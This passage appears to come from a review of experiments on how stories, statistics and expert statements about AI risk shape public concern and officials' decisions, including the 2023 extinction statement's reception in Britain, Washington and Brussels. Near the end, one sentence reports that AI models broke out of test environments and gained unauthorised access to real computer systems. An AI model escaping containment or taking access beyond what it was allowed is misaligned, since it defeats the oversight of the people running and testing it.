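A story about one person can also reduce support for a policy. Hart and colleagues describe experiments by the political scientist Shanto Iyengar, in which Americans who read about one poor person supported welfare less than those who read about poverty across the country. In an earlier study by Hart, people who read about many polar bears threatened by climate change supported climate policy more than people who read about one. The number of bears did not affect what they were willing to do at home.

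One explanation is that a story about one person can lead readers to blame that person. Someone who reads about a man who lost his savings to a deepfake may decide that he should have been more careful. Figures showing that thousands of people fell for the same trick make it harder to blame the victims and easier to see a problem that only a government or a company could fix. But Hart and colleagues measured policy support alongside donations and found no effect on policy support in either direction, so this reversal is no more certain than the original effect.

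### Experiments with messages about AI

The closest test of these ideas for AI risks began as an honours thesis by Tabi Ward. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes how 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one short story about facial recognition bias, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. Each story came in two versions, one about a single victim and one with statistics about the scale of the problem. The researchers measured participants' concern about AI before and after they read the story.

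Every story raised concern. The versions with one victim raised it more, but only by 0.06 of a point on the concern scale, with a margin of error from about 0.01 to 0.11. Readers also rated those versions as more vivid. After the researchers controlled for vividness, the remaining difference of 0.02 was too small to distinguish from zero. They concluded that vividness explained the effect.

That conclusion is plausible but weaker than it sounds. The researchers assigned the type of victim at random, but they could not assign how vivid a reader would find the story. Readers may rate a story as more vivid because it alarmed them. The headline advice to "make it vivid" also rests on a very small difference, and reading about an AI harm in either form was enough to increase concern. The most compelling version described an identified victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, the only story in the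 set about an imagined future. This suggests that people can picture a harm that has not happened.

Hoes and Gilardi asked whether talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk increased concern about catastrophe and did not reduce concern about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI neglect present harms. The result suggests that individual readers can worry about both. Institutions may be different, because a committee that spends a day on a hearing about extinction has one fewer day for discrimination or fraud.

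Raising concern about extinction is easier than getting people to do something about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers offer three reasons: people avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they have no personal experience they can relate to an AI takeover.

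A ranking of topics cannot test these explanations, reasonable as they are, because losing a job differs from extinction in how close it is, how easy it is to picture, how likely people think it is and whether they know somebody it has happened to. The first explanation does not easily account for *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that reminded millions of viewers of death and still changed opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the Second World War. If that is right, the main obstacle is the lack of a precedent, and the fear of death matters less.

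Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a larger trial with 3,467 British adults, published in March 2026. Its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described a plan to compare messages about harms such as job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risk, and to measure whether people would take steps such as signing a petition. In the published trial, extinction scored 14 out of 100 on willingness to act, the lowest of the harms tested. Environmental harms reportedly scored 100 and job losses 58. Because the top score is exactly 100, the index is probably relative, so extinction's score does not mean that 14 per cent of people were willing to act.

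Extinction scored low in both studies, but jobs came near the top in one and well below the top in the other. Differences in country, wording or the list of alternatives could explain the disagreement over jobs. The low scores for extinction also count against the idea that people respond to the share of a group at risk, since extinction would kill everyone. Perhaps the share matters only when people believe that the deaths will happen unless somebody acts, as they did with the girl in the well.

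Abel Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, and his co-authors found in an online experiment that negative messages about AI's energy use increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidising AI adoption. It made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the messages.

All of these messages were short, whereas the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026 got about an hour. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed that audience before and after a talk by Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys.

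Asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or something similarly bad if companies went largely unimpeded, the median respondent chose the band from 40 to 60 per cent before the event and the band from 60 to 80 per cent after it. That looks like a jump of 20 points, but the bands exaggerate it. The mean rose by about 6 points, and 54 of the 89 did not change their answer. The change depended on how much people already knew:

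| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One would expect this pattern if information was responsible, because newcomers had the most to learn. But there was no control group, the audience had chosen to come, and people may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard argue for an hour. The speaker was also one of the two researchers. The fall among experts is based on two people.

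### Which comparisons change only one thing

Most of these studies changed several things at once, so they cannot show which kind of concreteness was responsible. A few come closer.

| Comparison | What differs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small and Loewenstein: recipient chosen already, or about to be | Identification alone | More giving once chosen |
| Jenni and Loewenstein: "a person" or a young secretary | Mainly vividness | No reliable difference |
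| Hart and colleagues: the same text with a photograph, a map or no picture | Mainly vividness | No difference |
| Hart and colleagues: mothers in the United States or in Kenya | Closeness | Stronger feelings about Americans, but no larger donations |
| Small and colleagues: Rokia's story with or without statistics | Information | Less giving with statistics |
| Ward's AI stories: one victim or statistics | Vividness and information | Slightly more concern with one victim |
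| Trippenbach and colleagues: extinction or other AI harms | All three, and the harm itself | Extinction lowest |
| Kestin and Soares: before and after a talk | Information, and an hour with a persuasive speaker | Higher estimates, mainly among newcomers |

Vividness performs poorly when researchers test it on its own, at least in studies of charity and rescue, while closeness performs better. In Hart's experiment, American readers felt more, and were readier to volunteer, when the mothers they read about were American rather than Kenyan. They were also far more supportive of government help, but that difference is hard to interpret because one group judged bills to help Americans and the other judged bills to help Kenyans. The evidence on information is thin and mixed. Statistics reduced gifts to Rokia, but a request for $5 is a poor model of a warning, in which figures may be the only reason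 to believe the danger exists.

None of the AI experiments isolates the effect of closeness or information. An experiment that did would describe the same harm to every reader, such as an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a hospital's computers for three days. It would vary whether readers learn that the hospital is their local one, read about nurses working out doses by hand in a dark ward, or see test results showing how much of the attack an AI system could carry out. Including or omitting each detail gives eight versions, and about 3,100 readers would be enough to detect an average effect of 0.05 for each detail, though not to study how the details interact. This would be more useful to people who warn governments than another ranking of topics, because they can choose how to describe a danger but seldom which one to warn about.

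### Concern, support and action

A message may change people's feelings but not their behaviour, as Moche and colleagues found with charity. In two large experiments on AI persuasion, with 14,779 participants, talking to a chatbot raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But there was no evidence that the chatbots' effects on attitudes were correlated with their effects on behaviour. The message that raises the most concern may therefore not be the one that gets the most signatures.

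People are also poor judges of what will move them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a 2026 study in which people said they preferred gentle, polite messages about the climate. When the researchers tested messages on 350,000 people on social media, urgent instructions with pictures of local damage did better. Those messages were vivid and close to home, and they offered a remedy by telling readers what to do. However, engaging with a post takes little effort, and signing a petition takes only a little more.

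Surveys on AI show a similar gap. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Yet in their own survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. At Harvard, 93 per cent of respondents agreed even before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, though they did not have to say what they would give up for it.

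Support for "regulation" is similarly vague. People can favour it and still oppose a particular bill once they hear what it would cost or who would lose their jobs. Of the AI studies here, only Brodeur's focused on support for government measures, and even that is quite different from a vote on the text of a bill.

### Why the results carry over only indirectly to officials

Ward's participants were members of the public recruited online, who the researchers warn may not resemble the people who make decisions about AI. Officials also judge appeals under different conditions from donors. A donor usually sees one appeal at a time, while an official, or the staffer who reads for him, compares dangers that compete for the same money and time. Small and colleagues describe experiments by Kogut and Ritov in which people gave more to one identified child than to a group when they saw only one of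 the two appeals, but gave similar amounts when they saw both. If officials behave the same way, a vivid story should lose some of its force in a budget meeting, though it might still help get the meeting held.

The other route is through voters. A message worries people, they rank AI higher among their concerns, they write letters or change their votes, and a legislator notices. The message can lose its effect at any of these steps. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the ranking is what matters, because when the public cares little about an issue, officials and organised interests settle it among themselves. Their best example is the rise in searches for "AI regulation" in late August 2025, after newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of Adam Raine. Those stories had identified victims, any parent could feel close to them, and they were news, so we can't tell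 from the searches which of these features mattered.

Even widespread public concern may not be enough to change policy. Political scientists who examined nearly 1,800 policy questions in the United States found that the preferences of average citizens had almost no independent effect on what the government did. Few voters were paying attention to many of these issues, so the finding does not show that a roused public is powerless. But it does mean that a message that raises average concern by a fraction of a point is unlikely to change a law by doing so. Only experiments on elected officials can show whether they respond to a vivid story as the public does.

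## What experiments on legislators and officials have found

One person's story can sway elected officials at least as easily as it sways the public. Cruz (2025), in *The Influence of Episodic Information on Political Elites*, surveyed about 300 elected officials in Chile, 93 per cent of them local. Each read about a patient who had just been treated at a public hospital. Half learned that the staff had treated him badly and that he would never go back, although only about 1 per cent of patients complained. The others learned that he was delighted, although about 20 per cent complained. On average, the first group rated the hospital 4.3 out of 10, and the second group, whose hospital drew far more complaints, rated it 6.8.

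Cruz gave the same texts to 1,325 members of the public, who reacted much as the officials did. After reading about the bad experience, they rated the hospital 4.8, and those with higher education rated it 5.0. If anything, the officials relied on the story more than the public did.

The experiment gave the story some advantages over the statistic. Jorge's opinion was emphatic, while nobody told the officials what a normal rate of complaints would be. In earlier surveys, about 17 per cent of patients in Chile's municipal health services were dissatisfied, so 20 per cent might have looked ordinary to an official who knew that. The story also always came first, and no group read the statistic alone. The experiment shows that a single percentage given without context did not outweigh a strong anecdote, but it does not show that officials ignore statistics in general.

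Cruz also tested officials' memory. At the start of the survey, they read either about one man's bad experience with the tax service or about the percentage of users who complained. Later they wrote down what they remembered, and coders scored the answers from 0 for nothing relevant to 2 for an accurate account. Answers averaged 0.79 for the story and 0.59 for the statistic, so officials remembered the story better, but neither well. In a third experiment, officials chose which of two newspaper articles to read. About 80 per cent picked the article on drought over the one on wildfires, whether or not its headline quoted a resident.

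### Stories and support for a law

Rating a hospital is easier than backing a law, and American experiments on policy support have found stories less effective. Niederdeppe, Roh and Dreisbach (2015), in *How Narrative Focus and a Statistical Map Shape Health Policy Support*, tested messages about "food deserts", poor areas that are far from a supermarket, on 496 state legislators. Some legislators read about Jason, an overweight boy in Philadelphia who was trying to lose weight. Others read a similar account of the city's children in general. Half of each group also saw a map of food deserts across the United States. All four versions ended with three remedies, such as grants to help small grocers sell healthy food. A fifth group read nothing.

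When the researchers asked legislators for their thoughts, those who had read Jason's story without the map wrote an average of 0.46 objections each, compared with about 0.2 in the other three groups. One replied, "I doubt the location of a supermarket is going to fix Jason's problem." These objections fit Iyengar's finding that a story about one poor person can lead readers to blame him. Adding the map removed the difference, perhaps because it showed that Jason's neighbourhood was not unusual.

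But none of the messages clearly increased support for the remedies. On a five-point scale, support for the grants to grocers was 3.24 among legislators who had read nothing, 3.10 among those who had read only Jason's story, and 3.61 among those who had read only the story about the city's children. The differences from the group that read nothing could be due to chance, and with only about 90 legislators reading each version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Legislators who wrote more objections supported the policies less, but they may have objected because they already opposed them.

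Dodson, Parks and colleagues (2024), in *Effectively communicating with local policymakers*, found a larger disadvantage for stories. They sent each of 331 mayors, councillors and other local officials one of four briefs on how zoning rules could reduce obesity. One was a standard brief in plain language, one told stories about people living in two differently zoned areas, one presented the risks in simple figures and pictures, and one combined stories with risks. All four listed the same actions local governments could take.

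About 42 per cent of officials said they were likely to use the brief they had read, and no version did significantly better than the others on this. But 58.5 per cent of those who read the standard brief agreed that it gave local governments a strong reason to change their zoning, compared with 31.7 per cent of those who read the stories, even though the stories had a stronger emotional effect on readers.

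These results are compatible with the Chilean ones. The Chilean officials gave a quick opinion about a hospital they knew nothing else about, but a legislator who supports a new programme may have to defend it to colleagues who ask how common the problem is, and Jason's story does not show that. A story may therefore help an official remember a danger without providing much of a case for acting on it.

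### Staff, legislators and administrators

The best evidence on whether different officials want different things comes from a 2011 trial by Ross Brownson and colleagues. *The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers* (Petkovic, Welch and colleagues, 2016) includes it in a review of six trials. Brownson's team sent briefs on breast cancer screening to legislators, legislative staff and executive administrators in six American states, and 291 replied. Each brief featured either two personal stories or two statistics, with figures for the reader's state or for a smaller area. The remaining pages were identical and included recommendations, so even the story briefs contained plenty of data.

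Readers rated how likely they were to use the brief, from 1 to 5. With state figures, the average ratings were:

| Reader | Brief with stories | Brief with statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative staff | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Legislators | 3.1 | 4.1 |

Legislators preferred the statistics, staff had the opposite preference, and administrators showed no clear preference. The staff result is surprising, since staff read the briefings and draft the bills. They may have wanted material for speeches, but the trial did not include a question about their reasons.

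This table is too weak a basis for writing two versions of every warning. Three kinds of official and four briefs make twelve groups of about 24 people each, and the margin of error on each group's average is about half a point. The chance of seeing differences this large by luck was 4.1 per cent for staff and 1.8 per cent for legislators. A common correction for testing three groups would require a chance below 1.7 per cent, and neither result meets that threshold. Only 35 per cent of those contacted replied, and Petkovic and colleagues judged the risk of bias from missing data to be high.

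Later trials have not settled the question. Niederdeppe and colleagues excluded 55 staff members who had filled in the survey meant for legislators, and researchers who e-mail a legislator's office usually can't tell who opened the message. Researchers have studied administrators less than legislators or their staff, although administrators write the rules and carry out the orders.

When surveyed, 92 per cent of the local officials in the zoning trial said that data on their own area were important in deciding what to work on, and the same share said this of constituents' needs and opinions. Cost-effectiveness was important to 89 per cent, they said, and scientific evidence to 81 per cent. Only 44 per cent said that personal interest was important, though some of the others may have been reluctant to admit it.

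State legislators also care who brings the information. *Comparison of Research Framing Preferences and Information Use* (Morshed, Dodson and colleagues, 2017) compared 265 legislators with 77 advocates who worked on cancer and its causes. Both groups wanted research that was brief, clear and timely, with costs and policy options. Legislators under 50 rated the importance of hearing it from someone they knew or respected at 4.4 out of 5, while advocates under 50 rated this at 3.6. Advocates cared more than legislators about whether the information was unbiased. Advocates who choose evidence by their own standards may therefore put too much effort into showing that it is neutral and too little into finding a messenger the legislator trusts.

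Brevity matters because officials don't read much of what they receive. In an older survey that Dodson and colleagues cite, policymakers said they read in detail 27 per cent of what they received and never got to 35 per cent of it. Yet when researchers examined 100 policy briefs on obesity, the briefs averaged five pages and a first-year university reading level.

### What officials ask for and what they open

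Officials' stated preferences do not reliably predict what they do. In *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) tested two of the most popular requests, local data and costs, by e-mailing 6,509 state legislators about child maltreatment and other childhood traumas. One version gave figures for the legislator's own state and the cost to its public services. A second gave the state figures without the cost, and a third gave only national figures. The subject lines differed in the same way.

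The first e-mail had an open rate of 22.8 per cent with state figures and costs, 14.8 per cent with state figures alone and 18.5 per cent with national figures. Adding costs seemed to raise the open rate, but state figures alone did worse than national ones. The cost information made a difference only among Democrats, even though Republicans in a 2017 survey had been especially likely to call economic evidence important.

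Even the benefit of including costs is uncertain. The researchers assigned whole states to each version so that colleagues would not compare e-mails, and the differences were no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for assignment by state. Legislators also decide whether to open an e-mail before reading most of it, so the result mainly reflects the effect of subject lines. Including costs did not lead more legislators to click through to the policy brief or ask the researcher for advice.

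In the zoning trial, officials who said that local data were important to them had about seven times the odds of saying they would use the brief. Dodson and colleagues recommend including local data wherever possible. That is sensible, but the trial can't show that it works, because it did not compare briefs with and without local data. Officials who value local data may be keener on evidence of any sort. The estimate is also imprecise, and the true odds ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 53.

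### How much detail officials take in

Nearly all these experiments varied the form of the evidence but kept its quantity about the same. None tested whether a warning was more effective when it explained how the harm would happen, or when it included a remedy. They therefore offer some guidance on whether to open with a story, but much less on how specific to be.

A small trial in Kenya compared ways of presenting evidence to 65 health professionals involved in policy and care for newborns and children. Some received a full systematic review, which is a long technical summary of all the research on a question. Others received the review with a table of its main findings, and the rest received a short summary, a longer prose report and the full review. The extra material made little difference to how many questions people answered correctly. But those given the summary, report and review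 found the evidence more valuable and accessible, and 53 per cent of all participants preferred the prose report, while 25 per cent preferred the full review. This suggests that someone warning about AI can put the technical detail behind a short summary without losing much.

Even specialists can miss a detail when it is in a footnote. Another trial in the same review tested experts who were writing guidelines on preventing blood clots. When the table itself stated the period that a risk covered, 58 per cent answered a question about it correctly, compared with 11 per cent when the period was in a footnote. Legislators are unlikely to be more careful, so a warning about AI that depends on a condition, such as a model being available for anyone to download, should state that condition in the same sentence as the claim.

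The precision of a result is harder to convey. Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville studied how policymakers, practitioners and researchers at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops changed their minds after seeing the results of development programmes. Participants responded more to good news than to bad, and took too little account of how uncertain a result was. In related work, policymakers cared more about whether a study applied to their own setting than about how rigorous it was. They would accept a programme whose effect on school enrolment was 6.3 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended it.

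Jonas Hjort and colleagues found that Brazilian mayors behaved differently. The mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of studies and changed their beliefs in response. They valued large studies more than small ones, but on average did not care whether a study came from a rich or poor country. The two projects used different methods and studied different people, so it is unclear whether precision or context generally matters more to officials.

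More detail also has less effect on readers who already have an opinion. In one trial in Petkovic's review, researchers gave a brief on agricultural programmes to people who regularly read about international development, most of them not officials. Many who had no opinion about the evidence formed one after reading the brief, but those who already had an opinion did not change it. That would be a reason to brief officials early, before a subject has divided them.

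### When information changed what officials did

Researchers have so far mostly measured ratings, intentions or clicks, which cover little beyond attention among the six policy steps. A few have measured what officials did afterwards.

In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) randomly chose 3,034 state legislators on health committees to receive up to 75 e-mails over about a year, and another 1,016 to receive none. Each e-mail came from a researcher, linked to a short fact sheet on a current problem and offered to answer questions. The team then searched the legislators' social media posts about COVID-19 for about 200 phrases associated with research.

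Legislators who received the e-mails wrote 24 per cent more posts containing such phrases. The absolute difference was small, at an average of 1.59 posts compared with 1.36 over sixteen months, and about 70 per cent of legislators wrote none. Posts with statistical or analytical terms rose by 67 per cent. Posts about producing or sharing new research fell by about 69 per cent. The paper's abstract gives this fall as 31 per cent, apparently because the ratio between the groups was 0.31. Perhaps legislators who had plenty of fact sheets saw less need for new studies.

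A search for phrases does not show whether a legislator understood the research or described it correctly. The e-mails were also timely and brief, and they put legislators in touch with an expert, but the trial cannot separate the effects of these advantages. It does show that repeated, relevant information can change what legislators say in public, which is the second policy step.

The evidence on the later steps is thinner but more encouraging. In an earlier experiment that Scott and colleagues cite, legislators who received a non-partisan technical briefing on a bill were 60 per cent more likely to support it. That increase is relative, so it could mean a rise from 10 to 16 per cent of legislators. Still, the briefing dealt with a specific bill, which gave legislators a way to act on the information.

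Staff in some Canadian public health departments received seven e-mails with short summaries and recommendations on ways to promote healthy weight in children. Their departments later reported an average of 1.7 more policies and programmes than before, while departments that had only been told about a research website reported no increase. Departments whose staff received the e-mails and could also consult an adviser on using the research reported no increase either. This is puzzling if personal contact matters as much as legislators say, though the staff may not have known the adviser.

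Hjort's second experiment in Brazil is the clearest case of information leading to executive action. The researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. The remedy was specific, cheap, supported by evidence and within the mayors' powers. An official warned that AI might help someone make a biological weapon has a much harder job, because any remedy is likely to be expensive or disputed and may require a new law.

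### Messages about AI

No published experiment appears to have tested how officials respond to warnings about AI-enabled biological attacks, cyber-attacks or extinction. In the closest experiment, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to e-mail American state legislators about AI policy. Some messages told a story and others gave expert information, and they presented AI as either an ethical or an economic issue. The stories engaged legislators about as well as the expert information. But the researchers measured engagement by actions such as following a link, and the messages were not about catastrophes.

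Surveys suggest that officials could use more information about AI. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local American officials in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Most supported government oversight of AI, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it. A majority of Republicans supported regulation in the second survey but not in the first. If the trial on agricultural programmes is a guide, officials who feel poorly informed should be easier to influence than those who have already made up their minds, though many more of them will have an opinion by late 2026.

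Health research may not predict how legislators respond to warnings about AI. A legislator who reads about breast cancer or obesity probably knows someone affected, and the statistics describe things that have already happened to many people. A story about an AI-assisted epidemic would be hypothetical. Its statistics would come from laboratory trials and tests of AI models, and no map of past cases could show that the story was typical. A sceptical legislator might therefore object even more than those who read about Jason, or he might have fewer objections ready because the subject was new to him.

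Another problem is that people who agree to read a policy brief for a researcher are probably more interested in evidence than their colleagues. Only 7 per cent of legislators answered Niederdeppe's invitation, and about 4 per cent of local officials completed Dodson's survey. E-mail experiments avoid this problem because they include officials who delete the message. An organisation that already briefs legislators about AI could run one by randomly assigning offices to receive a warning alone, a warning with evidence, or a warning with evidence and a proposed remedy. It could then record who asks for a meeting, raises the subject at a hearing or sponsors a bill.

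## What the one-sentence statement on extinction risk changed

Officials' reactions to one very general warning about AI are on public record. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the statement, according to Roose's *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also listed specialists in pandemics,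 climate change and nuclear technology, professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia. The signatories included one American legislator, Congressman Ted Lieu, but no leader of Meta.

The statement contains almost none of the five kinds of detail. It implies a target, since extinction would kill everyone, but gives no pathway, evidence, date or remedy. It describes no method and draws attention to no particular weapon, so it could hardly have helped an attacker. In terms of the rule for when acting is worth the cost, the signatories told officials that the loss, L, was as large as a loss can be. They gave no figure for the probability, p, and no information officials could use to estimate what a response would cost or achieve.

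### Why the organisers kept it to one sentence

The organisers had a recent example of how detail can lose support. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, had published a letter calling for a six-month pause on developing the largest AI models. More than 1,000 people signed it, but few came from the leading AI companies. Altman complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", as David Meyer recalled in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023). The new statement, which Altman signed, did not call for a pause.

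Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that a long menu of interventions would have diluted the message. He told Fortune that in a longer text "people might object to small details". People could sign the single sentence whether they feared an engineered virus or losing control of an AI system, whether they wanted to license AI companies or close them, and whether they put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent or 50 per cent. Bova (2023), in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*, reported that Hendrycks e-mailed journalists a list of ways AI could lead to extinction, including AI-designed biological weapons, but signatories did not have to endorse the list because it was not in the statement.

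The text contained so little that its power to persuade depended on who had signed it. An official who can't judge an argument about AI can still see who is making it, and Morshed and colleagues found that legislators care who that is. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives a related aim, to create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried. Worried experts would then know that others shared their concern, and would risk less by speaking up.

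The 350 signatures are much weaker evidence than 350 independent judgements would be, because the signatories had read much of the same research and some worked for the same few companies. The signatures show that many well-informed people thought the danger deserved attention, but not that they agreed on what the danger was.

### The British government

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, responded the day the statement appeared. According to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*, he retweeted it with the comment that the government was "looking very carefully at this" and told broadcasters that he wanted worried people to be reassured.

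Sunak already knew about the subject before the statement came out. On 18 May he had promised "guardrails" for AI (LBC, *‘Guardrails’ will be put in place to regulate growth of AI*, 2023). Six days later he met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and they discussed risks including "existential threats", according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). By then he also had a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI models, which Sanchez-Graells dates to March in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation* (2023). When broadcasters asked Sunak about the statement, he pointed to his meeting with the executives.

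The government announced on 7 June, eight days after the statement, that it would host an international summit on AI safety. The timing suggests a connection, but Sunak had already raised AI with other leaders at the G7 summit in Japan, and the account of his meeting with the executives described Britain as well placed to lead international discussion.

Sunak's speech of 26 October 2023 is the clearest use of the statement by a head of government. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) quoted the whole sentence and openly appealed to the signatories' authority, arguing that leaders had to act because so many of the technology's biggest developers "themselves warn of these risks".

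But he had more to go on than their authority. The government published its own analysis of the risks that day, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. It described several ways AI could cause harm, such as help with making chemical or biological weapons, cyber-attacks and, in the most unlikely cases, a loss of human control. Sunak told the public that extinction was not something to lose sleep over. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models because companies should not be "marking their own homework", a good reason for testing even if extinction were impossible. He also declined to "rush to regulate".

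The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. In the Bletchley Declaration, the attending governments agreed to identify AI risks of shared concern and to develop their own policies based on them. They warned of "catastrophic" harm and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, but did not mention extinction. The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the science.

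After the statement, Britain mostly tried to learn more. The institute would test models and the report would collect research, and together they might supply the evidence that the statement lacked. That is a sensible response to a warning of enormous loss that gives no probability, since a mistaken law can do much more harm than a study.

### Washington and Brussels

On 31 March 2023, two months before the statement, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked White House press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre about extinction. He read her a prediction by an expert at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that without an indefinite pause in AI development "literally everyone on Earth will die". She chuckled at his delivery and said the administration already had a "comprehensive blueprint", as Asher (2023) reported in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*.

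On 30 May a reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether President Biden agreed with the new statement. She did not say, according to the White House's transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023). She replied that AI was one of the most powerful technologies of the time and that its risks had to be reduced first, almost word for word what the administration had written on 4 May in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023). She also attributed the statement to Elon Musk, who had signed the March letter but not this one. The next day, according to the White House's transcript, a reporter asked John Kirby of the National Security Council whether the council took the warning seriously. Kirby said it was "taking this extremely seriously" and, like Jean-Pierre, mentioned a recent meeting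 with technology executives.

On 1 June Biden told graduates of the Air Force Academy that some scientists feared AI could "overtake human thinking and planning". Fox News reported that he attributed this to eight scientists he had met in the Oval Office. That meeting may have influenced him more than any statement.

The tone had changed since March, but the statement was only one possible cause. Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris had met the heads of the AI companies early in May, and on 16 May Altman had told a Senate subcommittee that AI could "go quite wrong" and asked for regulation. The questions were also different, and a reporter who cites hundreds of scientists and executives is harder to laugh at than one who quotes a single researcher predicting that everyone will die. This may have been the statement's main effect in Washington, as the organisers wanted. They wrote in *Statement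 on AI Extinction* that they hoped to bring the risk "further into the overton window", the range of ideas that people can discuss without seeming extreme.

Congress had begun its hearings before the statement appeared, so the statement can't have prompted them. Later that year, more than 60 senators attended private forums on AI organised by Chuck Schumer, the majority leader. The forums produced a policy framework but no law, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Biden issued his executive order on AI in October, after more specific testimony about biological attacks.

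Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, cited the statement in her annual address of 13 September 2023. ANSA (2023) reported that she recalled the warning from "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" and called for a global panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Sunak proposed something similar six weeks later. The legislative process for the AI Act, the European Union's main response to AI, had begun in 2021 and was nearly complete by June 2023, so neither the statement nor the speech brought the Act about.

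### The objections

Critics said that talk of extinction would distract governments from harms that AI was already causing. Emily Bender, a computational linguist, tweeted that people should worry about what corporations were doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the computer system that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. Hendrycks replied that regulators could manage "urgent, ongoing harms" as well. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi support him as far as readers are concerned. The British case offers some support as far as governments are concerned, because Sunak assigned the new institute to examine bias and misinformation along with the most extreme risks, though this does not show how much time each would get.

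Others suspected the executives' motives. David Meyer argued that the lack of detail was "no doubt a big draw" for them, because the sentence made their technology sound powerful without restricting what they could do. The executives had proposed restrictions elsewhere. The week before the statement, Altman and two colleagues had called for an international agency like the one that monitors nuclear power. Altman had also supported licences for developers of the most advanced models, though licences can protect established companies from new competitors. But many signatories had no AI products to sell, and Hinton had left his job at Google that month so that he could speak freely. Meyer's objection is a good reason to discount the signatures of the executives, who gave up little by signing, but not those of the academics.

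Some sceptics thought AI was too immature to threaten anyone's existence. That argument became much harder to defend in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. These incidents do not show that extinction is likely. The statement gave no date, so nothing that happened in those three years could have proved it wrong. This protected the signatories from embarrassment but left officials with no way to check whether they were right.

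The statement's most serious weakness was that it proposed no remedy. Leaving out policies had made the broad coalition possible, and Hendrycks said he hoped the statement would inspire others to think about them. But without specific proposals, officials could cite the warning in support of whatever they already preferred. Sunak quoted it in a speech that rejected quick regulation, while von der Leyen cited it as the EU was completing a binding law. When asked about it, Jean-Pierre pointed to existing policy. None of them had to refuse a request, because nobody had made a specific one. The statement has remained useful as an introduction to the subject, and the campaign group ControlAI has used it in meetings with lawmakers.

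### Two later warnings

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's short Statement on Superintelligence did propose a remedy, a ban on developing AI systems far more capable than people. According to the text reproduced in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, governments should not lift the ban until scientists broadly agree that development would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The statement gave no pathway or evidence, and it did not specify who would measure scientific agreement or public support, or how.

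No government appears to have adopted the ban called for in the Statement on Superintelligence. Officials could welcome the 2023 statement without giving anything up, while a ban would have required them to confront some of the world's richest companies, so the lack of adoption doesn't show that proposing a remedy makes a warning less effective. If officials had accepted even part of the ban, the Statement on Superintelligence would have achieved more than the 2023 statement did.

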